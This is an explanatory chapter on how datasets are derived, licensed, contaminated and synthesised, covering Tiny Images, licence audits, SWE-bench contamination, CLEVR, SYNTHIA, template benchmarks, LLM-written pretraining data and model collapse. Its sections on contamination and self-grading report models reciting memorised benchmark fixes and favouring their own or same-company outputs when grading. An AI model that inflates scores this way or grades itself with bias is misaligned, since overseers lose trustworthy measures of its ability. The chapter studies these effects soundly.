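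One argument against erasing every copy of a dataset is that outside researchers may need it to find out why working systems that companies have trained on it fail for some groups. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between deletion and research, which the artist Trevor Paglen and the scholar Kate Crawford had raised earlier. A restricted archive could serve such research better than a file that anyone can download, although somebody would have to pay for it and decide who gets access.

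#### CIFAR-10 and the tiny images

CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning, is derived from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer officially available. Researchers at MIT published the larger dataset in 2008. They had built it by searching for tens of thousands of WordNet nouns on image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. A year later, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto selected 60,000 of these images and paid students to check that each one showed an object from one of ten categories, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks.

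The nouns came straight from WordNet, so they included racist and sexist insults, and the search engines had returned pictures of people for them. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane pointed this out in 2020. The makers withdrew the dataset within days and asked everyone to delete their copies. They said checking it by hand was not feasible because there were too many pictures, and their small size would make it hard for people to recognise what was in them.

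The withdrawal of Tiny Images did not cover CIFAR-10, which avoided the larger dataset's problem because none of its ten categories is offensive and people had checked its labels. It still consists of pictures copied from the web without asking the photographers. The withdrawal also made CIFAR-10 harder to study. In 2018, Benjamin Recht and colleagues selected about 2,000 more pictures from Tiny Images in the same way, to see whether models that did well on the old test pictures would do well on new ones. Most models' accuracy fell by several percentage points. Repeating that experiment now requires a copy of the withdrawn dataset.

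### How licences get lost

A derived dataset should come with the licences of its source datasets, but people often lose these when they copy and repackage the data. Mahari and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use to adapt language models after pretraining. For each dataset, annotators with legal guidance read the paper, the code repository and the download pages to find the licence its creators had chosen. If they found several, they applied the strictest conditions. They then compared the result with the licence listed on three websites where developers look for data.

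| Website | No licence listed | Listing more permissive than the audit's | Restricted datasets listed as free for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

In the third column, most of GitHub's 29% are datasets whose creators had set restrictions but for which the website listed no licence. A cautious developer would notice the gap and investigate. The last column shows the more dangerous cases, in which a developer who trusted the website would wrongly believe that commercial use was allowed. Hugging Face was much worse than GitHub on this measure, although its overall rate was slightly lower. A common cause was that contributors had applied the licence of the accompanying code to the data.

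After the review, the share of datasets with no licence fell to 31%. Mahari and colleagues suggest that developers can often treat these datasets as open to commercial use, because the creators set no conditions, though they say this depends on the country and on how much legal risk a developer will accept. The opposite reading is at least as natural, because copyright law normally reserves all rights in a work without a licence. Newer datasets are better documented, with only 12% of those from 2023 lacking a licence, compared with about half or more in the years before 2022.

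Merging datasets can create licence conflicts even when their records are complete. About 30% of the datasets have a *share-alike* condition, which requires anyone who adapts the data to publish the result under the same licence. If two datasets both have this condition but only one allows commercial use, a merged dataset cannot satisfy both licences. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage data frequently replace share-alike licences with other terms, sometimes looser ones.

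It is also unclear whether a licence on data applies to a model trained on it. MS-Celeb-1M was for non-commercial research only, yet Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories that offered models trained on it under licences that permit commercial use. ImageNet's terms have a similar restriction, but popular programming tools come with ImageNet-trained models that companies can download in seconds. A representative of one of these tools, Keras, said that a model generally has its own licence and does not inherit the data's, while a representative of another, PyTorch, said there was no official answer. If the Keras view is right, a company that is not allowed to train on a dataset can get nearly the same benefit from a model that someone else has trained on it. Dataset creators who want to prevent this have to mention models explicitly in the licence, as the Montreal Data License allows.

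### Test items that end up in training sets

If two datasets are derived from the same parent, an item can be in the training set of one and the test set of the other. Training a model on the first and testing it on the second then inflates its score. This is a form of *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Even careful researchers can miss it because they usually check for overlap only within their own dataset.

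Suppose a parent dataset contains 100,000 photographs. One team randomly selects 60,000 of them for training, and another randomly selects 5,000 for a test set. On average, 3,000 (60%) of the test photographs will also be in the training set. If a model correctly labels 80% of new photographs and 98% of those it trained on, its test score will be 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%, which is 10.8 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new photographs. The inflation will be smaller if the two teams added different labels, since the model will have trained on the shared photographs without their test labels.

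About 51,000 pictures in Visual Genome, a collection with detailed descriptions of objects, are also in COCO. In 2018, Peter Anderson and colleagues wanted to train on Visual Genome and test on COCO, so they kept every shared picture on the same side of the split in both datasets. This was possible because Visual Genome records which COCO picture each shared picture came from. People who use Localized Narratives have to take the same precaution, because it is also partly derived from COCO.

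Without such identifiers, overlaps are hard to notice. Liem and colleagues tried to trace the data behind five highly cited audio-processing papers, one of which tested speech software on 25 speech recognition datasets and several others. Three of its datasets, Aurora-4, CHiME-4 and WSJ0-2mix, came from the same *Wall Street Journal* readings, and half of TED-LIUM 3 was identical to TED-LIUM 2. Even where no test item was in a training set, good results on all of these datasets are weaker evidence of general ability than good results on the same number of independent datasets would be.

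If a parent dataset contains duplicates, the training and test sets derived from it can also overlap. In 2019, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that 3.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, another subset of the tiny images, had a close copy in the training set. Search engines often return the same picture for different queries, and the students who checked the labels had no reason to compare training pictures with test pictures.

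#### Shared parents on the web

For language models, the shared parent is often a public website. SWE-bench takes its problems from open-source projects, and developers train models on the same projects. To test for this overlap, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, while a second model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the correct fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

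Contamination can also help a model pass the flawed tests. If a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, skill alone won't help, but a model that remembers the original fix may supply the right name. A higher score on such problems is therefore mostly a sign that the model saw them or their fixes in training. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required and that the project had introduced in a later version.

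Developers can search their training data for test items, but derivation makes the copies harder to recognise. A search for identical runs of words will miss a translated question, and comparing file fingerprints will miss a cropped photograph. The search can also go wrong. As Liem and colleagues note, GPT-3's developers found that a bug had left some test items in its training data, but did not retrain the model because of the cost.

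Some benchmark makers add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and filter out the files containing it, or put the files behind a password. These measures do not help when the original material was public before the benchmark existed. Others keep the questions or answers secret, and tests of this kind now account for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index that includes HLE-Diamond. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because users have to rely on a test's makers to check it. Outsiders could find the wrong answers in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions.

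## Generating synthetic data

If no existing dataset is suitable and recording a new one would cost too much, a team can generate instances with a simulator, a template or a language model. For data quality, the main difference between these methods is how they produce the labels.

| Generator | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Models of objects and rules for placing them | A program arranges a scene and calculates what a camera or other sensor would record | Images or sensor readings, with labels copied from the scene description |
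| Template | A sentence with blanks and lists of words | A program or a person fills in the blanks | Sentences whose correct answers follow from the pattern |
| Language model | A prompt, usually with a topic, examples or a source text | The model writes a continuation, one token at a time | Varied text, with answers that may be wrong |

### Simulators and exact labels

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) describes a dataset that tests whether models can reason about pictures. A program generated its 100,000 images of simple objects and almost a million questions about them.

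1. It draws up a random list of three to ten objects. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and has a position on the ground.
2. The graphics software Blender turns the list into a picture, with small random changes to the lights and camera.
3. The program picks one of 90 families of questions and fills in the blanks, for example to ask "How many red things are there?" Each question comes with a series of operations: take all the objects, keep the red ones, count them.
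4. It carries out these operations on the list. If the list contains two red objects, the answer is 2.

The labels are exact because the list existed before the picture, so nobody had to label the picture by eye and risk missing a half-hidden sphere, as people sometimes do. When Johnson and colleagues put 5,500 of the questions to Mechanical Turk workers, the majority answer was right about 93% of the time.

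A program that generates data can also remove shortcuts that let a model answer without the intended reasoning. CLEVR's generator rejects questions with more than one possible answer or a redundant clue, such as "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there is only one cube. It also balances the answers within each family of questions. A model that saw only the questions could name an object's shape about a third of the time and its colour about an eighth of the time, no better than guessing. In a similar test on SNLI, where crowd workers wrote the sentences, a model was right 67% of the time. But CLEVR's world is so small that a hand-written program could do well on it and be useless elsewhere, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge.

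*The SYNTHIA Dataset* (Ros, Sellart and colleagues, 2016) applied the same principle to street scenes. Its images come from a virtual city built in the game engine Unity, with traffic, pedestrians, four seasons and changing light. The dataset has 13,400 images from random positions and about 200,000 from four simulated drives. Every object in the city has a category number, so the software can produce a copy of each image that shows every pixel's category instead of its colour. It also records each pixel's distance from the camera. Labelling one real street photograph in this way for the Cityscapes dataset took more than 90 minutes. At that rate, labelling SYNTHIA by hand would have taken over 300,000 hours.

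### Measuring the domain gap

Simulated images have exact labels but aren't fully realistic. Simulated streets have cleaner surfaces and simpler shadows than real ones, and the simulator's designers may have left out things like roadworks or scaffolding. A model trained on these images usually does worse on real streets, another example of the domain gap.

To measure the gap, researchers train the same model once on real data and once on synthetic data, then test both versions on the same real images. For models that label every pixel, the usual score is *intersection over union*, which *FD-DB* (2026), a method for making synthetic images look more realistic, defines as

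**IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|**

*P* is the set of pixels that the model assigns to a category, and *G* is the set that actually belongs to it. If the model marks 100 pixels as road, 120 pixels are actually road, and 80 are in both sets, the two sets together contain 140 distinct pixels. The score is then 80/140, or 57%. The mIoU is the mean score over all categories.

In *RealDriveSim*, Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between simulated and real lidar data, using a simulated dataset of 133,780 frames and two real datasets. They then fine-tuned the model trained on simulated data with different amounts of real data.

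| Training data | mIoU on SemanticKITTI | mIoU on SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic only | 28.2 | 34.8 |
| Synthetic, then 1% of the real data | 49.8 | 44.1 |
| Synthetic, then 10% of the real data | 56.1 | 50.0 |
| Synthetic, then all the real data | 63.5 | 59.0 |

On SemanticKITTI the gap was 32.1 points, and adding 1% of the real data closed about two-thirds of it. The comparison has no model trained on that 1% alone, so some of the improvement might have come without any synthetic data. The last row is stronger evidence that synthetic data helps, because it shows an improvement even when the model had all the real data.

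Synthetic data can have the wrong content as well as the wrong appearance. Jadon and colleagues also trained a model on Synscapes, a synthetic dataset designed to resemble Cityscapes. It scored 51.7 on Cityscapes but only 35.4 on BDD100K, which shows American roads. A model trained on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which is set in an imitation of California, scored 45.1 on Cityscapes and 43.7 on BDD100K. Waymo's real scenes from San Francisco also had the wrong content for a detector that had to work in the suburbs.

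Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* helps separate the two causes by recreating real driving videos in a game engine. Researchers can then run the same software on a real video and its virtual copy. Since the cars and roads are in the same places, most of the difference in results must come from how the copy looks.

### Narrowing the gap

#### Random variation

One way to narrow the gap between synthetic and real images is to make the synthetic ones less realistic but far more varied. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator randomly changes the lighting, colours, textures and camera angle. If the training images differ enough from each other, the model may treat a real photograph as one more variation.

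Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, used randomized images to train car detectors. Their program placed up to 14 cars in a scene, covered them in random textures, added stray cones and pyramids, lit everything from random directions and put the result over an unrelated photograph. They trained three detectors on 100,000 of these images and, separately, on 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI, then tested them on 500 real photographs from KITTI. Although Virtual KITTI copied the streets in the test, the random images gave better results for two of the detectors, by 7 and 10 points, and slightly worse results for the third.

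The researchers also switched off one kind of variation at a time. With every kind on, the score in this experiment was 73.7. It fell to 67.6 with fixed lighting and to 69.0 without random textures. Removing the cones and pyramids lowered it by only about a point.

Too much randomness can hurt training, since a model shown cars floating at odd angles does not learn that parked cars stand in rows. *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018) kept the variation but placed objects in plausible positions. Models trained on its images did better on KITTI than models trained on two other synthetic datasets or on real photographs from BDD100K, which were taken in a different country and matched the test images less closely.

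Developers can also vary the style of finished images. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) did this for near-infrared cameras in cars. It raised one model's median mIoU on real images from 21.57 to 50.44 without training the model on any labelled real images.

#### Adding real images

Tremblay and colleagues trained their best detector further on 6,000 real photographs. It scored 98.5, compared with 96.4 for a detector trained on the real photographs alone. They chose when to stop training based on the test score, so all these figures are probably a little high.

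Ros and colleagues trained on real and synthetic images together from the start, with six real and four synthetic images in each batch. The table shows average accuracy per category for the larger of their two networks.

| Real test set | Real training images only | SYNTHIA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid (Cambridge) | 52.8 | 62.5 | 72.1 |
| KITTI (Karlsruhe) | 51.5 | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| LabelMe (many cities) | 60.1 | 50.0 | 64.4 |
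| CBCL (Chicago) | 53.4 | 56.9 | 53.5 |

SYNTHIA looks nearly as good as real data here, but it had 13,400 images, while each real training set had only 200 or 300. The team also shrank every image to 180 by 120 pixels, which hides unrealistic detail. The synthetic images helped most with categories that were rare in the real ones. On CamVid, accuracy rose from 34% to 75% for pedestrians and from 25% to 79% for cyclists. But on the other three test sets, the mixture lowered the share of all pixels labelled correctly by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Most pixels belong to large categories such as buildings and road, which the real images already covered well.

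Too much synthetic data can also make a model perform worse on real data. In *Towards Generating Realistic 3D Semantic Training Data for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers kept all their real training data and added increasing numbers of generated scenes. The score on real data peaked when they added 75%, then fell as the model learned more of the generated scenes' peculiarities.

### Filled-in templates

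Templates give similar control over text. For WinoBias, the 2018 test of gender stereotypes, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues started with 40 occupations, US statistics on how many women work in each, and two sentence patterns. In the first pattern, one person does something to another and a clause with a pronoun gives the reason, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The reason shows that "he" is the physician. The team then swapped the pronoun for "she", which still refers to the physician but goes against the stereotype.

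The result was 3,160 sentences, half of which fit the stereotypes. The two halves differ only in gender, so any difference in accuracy must come from gender. The three systems the team tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher (out of 100) on the stereotypical half. This effect would be harder to isolate with scraped sentences, because a real sentence about a female physician differs from one about a male physician in many other ways.

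A small set of templates can also produce many examples. Winogender, a similar test from the same year, has 60 occupations with two sentences for each, two ways of naming the other person and three pronouns, which makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 school maths problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Many models did worse on the new versions, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals.

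The drawback is that the language is narrow. Nearly every WinoBias sentence mentions two workers, contains one pronoun and follows one of two structures, so a system could learn to handle these patterns and still rely on stereotypes in a novel or a news report. To test systems on more natural language, Shahar Levy and colleagues searched real text in 2021 and found about 108,000 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person with a stereotyped role. These sentences are far more varied, but the matching was automatic, so some labels are wrong.

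### From Self-Instruct to rewriting the web

A language model can write about almost anything in almost any style, but it does not start from a scene or a pattern that determines the right answer.

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in December 2022, was an early method for making post-training data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, such as suggesting a breakfast without eggs. A program prompted GPT-3 with eight tasks at a time to generate new ones, then had it write an answer to each. The program discarded any task worded too much like an existing one and added the rest to the pool for later prompts. This produced about 52,000 tasks. In a sample of 200, 92% made sense, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on an instruction-following test by 33 points, probably because even a wrong answer shows what form an answer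 should take.

In 2023, Microsoft's Phi models brought synthetic text into pretraining. The first, phi-1, was a small programming model trained on about 6 billion tokens of selected real code and text and just over 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, more than many much larger models. The developers varied the topic and intended reader to keep GPT-3.5 from writing the same textbook repeatedly. But a model writing without sources can use only the information it retained from training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of a later Phi model acknowledged that such data may have limited factual grounding and may make a model generate more false claims.

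Since then, many developers have had models rewrite web pages instead. The pages supply the facts and the variety, and the model changes the presentation. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of Nemotron-CC rewrote two trillion tokens. It also lists the cost of generating four open datasets, including the paper's own, FinePhrase.

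| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 |
| SYNTH | Specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 |

#### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a web page explains how to collect rainwater in a 200-litre barrel. A pipeline like FinePhrase's would process it as follows.

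1. **Seed.** The program takes the page from FineWeb, so it has already passed FineWeb's filters for spam, language and repetition.
2. **Prompt.** It adds an instruction to rewrite the page as a maths problem with a worked solution, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.
3. **Generation.** Given the maths instruction, SmolLM2 might write a problem in which rain fills the barrel at 8 litres a minute, and work out that this takes 25 minutes. The barrel comes from the page, but the model has made up the rate.
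4. **Filtering.** Developers commonly discard text that is unfinished, repetitive or too close to a benchmark question. FinePhrase's makers searched for overlaps with benchmarks and found 735 affected documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original web text.
5. **Checking.** A program can divide 200 by 8 and compare the result with the model's answer. It is much harder to check whether 8 litres a minute is realistic.

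Strict filtering for neat output might do more harm than good. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites from each of two models, Qwen 3's always included a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. But variety may explain only part of the difference, because SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, and rigid formatting had only a weak negative correlation (−0.29) with the trained model's performance.

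### Checking the answers automatically

A check improves a dataset only if it rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones. Suppose a share *p* of the generated answers is correct, and the check passes every correct answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers in the final dataset is then

**p / (p + (1 − p)f)**

| Correct before the check | Check catches half the errors | Check catches 95% | Check catches all |
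|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, as in Self-Instruct | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 10%, as on very hard problems | 18% | 69% | 100% |

A leaky check does the most damage on hard problems, where nearly everything that the model writes is wrong. This is why synthetic data is safer in fields with strict checks. There are three common kinds:

- **Running code.** The generator writes a program, and the computer runs it on tests. This catches many mistakes, but weak tests let others through, as the audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed.
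- **Verifying proofs.** Software such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. The remaining risk is in the translation, because a correct proof of a badly translated statement proves the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry avoided translation in 2024 by drawing random diagrams and having a program deduce what followed from each, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs.
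- **Comparing known answers.** The model solves a problem many times, and a program keeps the solutions that end in the published answer. Some of them will get there by luck or faulty reasoning, especially if the question is multiple-choice.

A biography or a piece of medical advice usually can't be checked by running it or comparing it with a single correct answer. Developers often have a second language model grade the text, but that model may share the first one's mistakes and have its own biases. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality justified, while older Claude models showed almost no such bias. A dataset filtered by a model may therefore contain more text in that model's style without being more accurate.

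### Synthetic and scraped text compared

Researchers test whether synthetic text is better for training than scraped text by training identical models on the same number of tokens and changing only the source. Kang and colleagues did this with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with rewritten web pages and new textbooks, both generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured loss, or how badly each model predicted human-written text it had not seen.

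Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as web text alone, at least in the larger runs. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds textbooks never did. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%.

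Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores across 12 benchmarks. The model trained only on highly rated FineWeb pages scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM, the best web dataset they tried, scored 13.77. The table shows the results of using rewritten versions of the FineWeb pages.

| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original web text |
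|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture of rewritten and web text beat either one alone every time, although on maths problems its lead over rewritten text alone is small enough to be due to chance. Adding web text mainly restored common sense and everyday language, which models learned poorly from the rewritten text. Rewriting made even low-rated pages useful, as a mixture of half rewritten low-rated pages and half highly rated originals scored 12.99, more than the highly rated pages alone.

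Niklaus and colleagues got the highest scores when 60% to 80% of the training text was synthetic, compared with about 30% in the earlier study by Kang and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two studies measured performance differently. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary human writing, which favours training on more of it. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions and so favour text in a question-and-answer format. The table format raised the score on one reading test, SQuAD, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average, while the score on HellaSwag fell. Some of the gain therefore comes from practice at the format of the tests. A developer who wants a model to write naturally has reason to stay closer to 30%.

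Comparisons based on equal training also leave out the computation needed to write the text. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two calculations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one. Writing a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about half as much computation as training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, it takes about 19 times as much as the training. The text can be reused to train many models, but a large generator is hard to justify if a small one does as well. In most of the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, generators above 1 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion.

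These experiments cover one round of generation and training, so they do not settle whether quality declines over many rounds, a problem known as model collapse.

### Test questions written by models

Language models can also write benchmarks, which is appealing when models master each new test within months and experts charge a lot to write questions. But a model may score higher on a test it wrote itself.

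Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Silencer*, 2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own tests, each other's, and comparable ones made by people. On average, a model that matched the group's average on the human-made maths test would score about 10% above the group's average on the maths test it had written. For language understanding, the advantage was about 6%.

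Most of the advantage that models had on tests they wrote came from wrong answers in the key, which accounted for 67% of the effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key will often make the same mistake when taking the test, and get a point for it. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong, and two models each get 80% of the questions with a correct key right. If the model that wrote the key repeats 70% of its errors and the other model happens to match 10% of them, the first scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 79% and the second scores 73%. The choice of topics and the style of writing had smaller effects.

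A model that writes a test has a larger advantage if it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write passages in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, translate all the passages into English and grade the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

| Translator | Test by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude Opus 4 |
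|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test. When an independent program did the grading, this bias was smaller but did not disappear. One cause was repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, languages in which the models had little training, 22% of Gemini's passages repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own garbled passages better than their rivals did. In major languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, so the differences between them were too small to measure. Xu and colleagues also found that a leading model could still reliably rank much weaker ones, because the bias was small compared with the differences in quality.

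The bias may extend to a whole model family, since related models often share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. The clearest evidence is from grading in *Play Favorites*, where GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to other models from the same company, while Llama and Mistral models did not. The bias was often small, but the leading models also differed only slightly from each other.

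Using several unrelated models reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues had the seven models reword each other's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. They then pooled the tests, giving more weight to those that agreed with the rest. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Pooling cannot correct an error that all the models share, but a program like CLEVR's avoids such errors because it computes its answers without using these models.

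## Training on the output of other models

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, either deliberately or because they unknowingly collect it from the web. One round of such training can help, as the experiments with rewritten web pages showed, but over many rounds small errors can build up, a process known as *model collapse*. Generated data can also pass on a model's traits without any visible sign, and using it may break the model provider's terms.

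### How repeated copying loses variety

The simplest example of model collapse uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has only two parameters: a mean and a variance.

1. Take *M* real measurements from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
2. Fit a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes these measurements most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is the average squared distance from x̄.
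3. Draw *M* new values from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ is the centre of this particular sample and the values lie closer to it than to the true mean. The two sets of distances are related by

**Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)²**

The left side has an expected value of *M*σ². The last term has an expected value of σ², because the variance of an average of *M* values is σ²/*M*. This leaves (*M* − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by *M* gives an expected fitted variance of σ²(1 − 1/*M*). Every round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after *k* rounds the share left is

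**(1 − 1/M)^k**

With *M* = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100), and the standard deviation is 61% of its original size. Values at least three standard deviations from the original mean occur about once in 370 draws from the original curve. If the mean hasn't moved, those values are now about five standard deviations out and occur about once in 1.4 million draws. But the mean also shifts, typically by 0.8 of an original standard deviation, so the final curve is narrower than the original and centred on a different value.

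The 37% figure is an average over many repetitions, and a few with unusually large variance pull it up. The median repetition keeps only about 13%. Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* in step 2 removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the expected variance then stays constant while the variance in each repetition still shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors tends to shrink. For example, a 10% rise and a 10% fall together multiply the variance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

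Collapse is slow if the samples are large. With a million values per round, it would take about a million rounds to lose as much variance as in the example. But the size of the dataset does not protect a rare word, whose survival depends on how often that word itself appears. Suppose a model simply learns how frequent each word is and then generates a new text of the same length. If a word happens not to appear in one generated text, the next model never learns it and the word is gone for good. A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives these chances of survival:

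| Times the word appears in the real text | Still in use after 10 rounds | Still in use after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Real language models give every word at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return. But *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse threatens small languages and dialects most, because models already assign them low probability.

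### The experiment that made collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models degrade as a bell curve does when it is repeatedly refitted to samples of its own output. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

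"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the real articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. For the next generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the artificial text. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

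In one experiment, fine-tuning a language model on real text reduced its *perplexity* on real articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Later generations trained only on artificial text lost 20 to 28 points of this 81-point improvement. The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

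Later generations of the model produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help; the models produced less suitable words, and perplexity doubled.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This probably made the loss of rare material worse. But every prompt came from a real article, so some human text reached each generation of models even in the harsher test.

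### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that existing web data remains when a new model comes out. They compared training in which each generation's output *replaces* the previous dataset with training in which it *accumulates* alongside the real data and all earlier output.

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. After each round, the model generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained a new model either on that dataset alone (replaced) or on it plus all the earlier data (accumulated). The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better. *Temperature* controls how random the generated text is, and at 0.3 a model mostly picks the most probable words.

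| Model | Round 1, real data | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The accumulated dataset was four times as large by round 4, which might have explained the whole difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues had the latest GPT-2 model write enough new text to match the accumulated dataset in size. The loss still rose, to 2.18. However, the slight improvement with accumulated data probably comes from longer training.

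They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's noisy predictions. If the first model's error is 1, the error after *n* rounds is

- **n** if new data replaces old data;
- **1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n** if new data replaces old data but the dataset grows each round;
- **1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²** if data accumulates.

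After 100 rounds, these sums come to 100, 5.2 and 1.63. The last sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). The batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by a fraction 1/*i* and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error.

The two papers disagree mainly about whether later models will still train on real data. Shumailov and colleagues also found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Keeping old data as new data is added is closer to current practice, because Common Crawl's old snapshots remain available and developers still use them.

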